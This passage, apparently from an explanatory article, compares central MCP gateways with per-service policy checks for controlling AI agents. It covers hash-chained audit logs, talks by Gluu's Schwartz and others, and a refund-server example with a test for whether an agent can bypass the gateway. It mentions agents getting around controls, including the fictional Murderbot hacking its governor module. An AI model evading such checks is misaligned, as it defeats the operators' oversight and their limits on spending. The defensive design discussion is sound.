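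The log also needs protection from tampering. Each entry in aiAuthZ's log includes a hash of the previous entry, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. But an attacker who controls the gateway could rewrite the entire log and recompute every hash. To guard against this, Kodathala proposes regularly copying the latest hash to storage that nobody can alter, which the operator has to set up.

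### One gateway, or a check in every service?

Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports a talk by Michael Schwartz, the head of the identity-software company Gluu, at the 2026 MCP Dev Summit in New York. Schwartz argued against relying on a central gateway. He said people like the gateway because it is a chokepoint, but relying on it implies that all traffic beyond it is trusted. Zero trust, the security principle that a request should not be trusted because of its place on the network, is supposed to avoid that assumption.

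Some designs make the assumption openly. In one, presented in a talk in favor of gateways (AI Engineer, 2026), internal servers treat the gateway as their trusted endpoint.

Schwartz wants a policy engine inside each service instead. He calls it a "Governor Module", after the device that controls the security robot in Martha Wells's *Murderbot* books. The robot has hacked its module, but an agent couldn't get at Schwartz's so easily because it would be in the service. He recommends writing the rules in Cedar, a policy language that software can analyze. Each module would keep its own log of decisions, and he accepts that people would need better tools to make use of so many logs.

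Unlike a gateway, the refund server can check the operation it is about to perform, after all translation and rewriting, so nothing can change the request between the check and the refund. The check also applies to callers who bypass the gateway.

The main argument for a central gateway is consistency. Another talk listed by MCP Dev Summit North America (2026) warned that teams accumulate servers with inconsistent authentication and have no single place to apply policy. Ping Identity, which sells a gateway, argues that without one, each server ends up with its own login, permission and audit logic. Traefik, another gateway vendor, claims the chance that fifty independent copies of an authorization check are all correct "approaches zero".

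Traefik's claim depends on how reliable each copy is. If each has a 99% chance of being correct and they fail independently, then:

```text
50 copies all correct:      0.99^50    ≈ 61%
1,000 copies all correct:   0.99^1000  ≈ 0.004%
```

So the argument is weak for a company with fifty careful teams and strong for one with a thousand services. It applies mainly to checks that each team writes for itself. Schwartz's modules could all run the same engine with centrally written rules, although a bug in that engine would then affect every service. The count also leaves out how much more damage a faulty gateway can do than one faulty copy.

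The two positions are easier to combine than the talks suggest. *What is an MCP gateway?*, from Cerbos, a company that sells authorization software, describes a gateway that enforces decisions made by a separate policy service. The refund server could use the same service, so that it and the gateway apply the same rules. In a talk summarized in *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories* (Liu, 2026), Cecilia Liu of Docker recommends several layers, including a gateway, isolated environments for the agents, and a company's existing identity systems.

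Omar controls his refund server, so he should have it check Lena's limit and the order's price, even if the gateway has already done so. He can't install anything at the payment provider, so the gateway may be the only place to apply his rules to calls that go there without passing through the refund server. The gateway is also better placed to enforce a limit that covers several services, such as the total an agent may spend in a day. He can test the arrangement by sending a harmless request, such as an order lookup, straight to each server from the agent's machine without a credential. If a server fulfills the request, the agent can bypass the gateway to reach that server.
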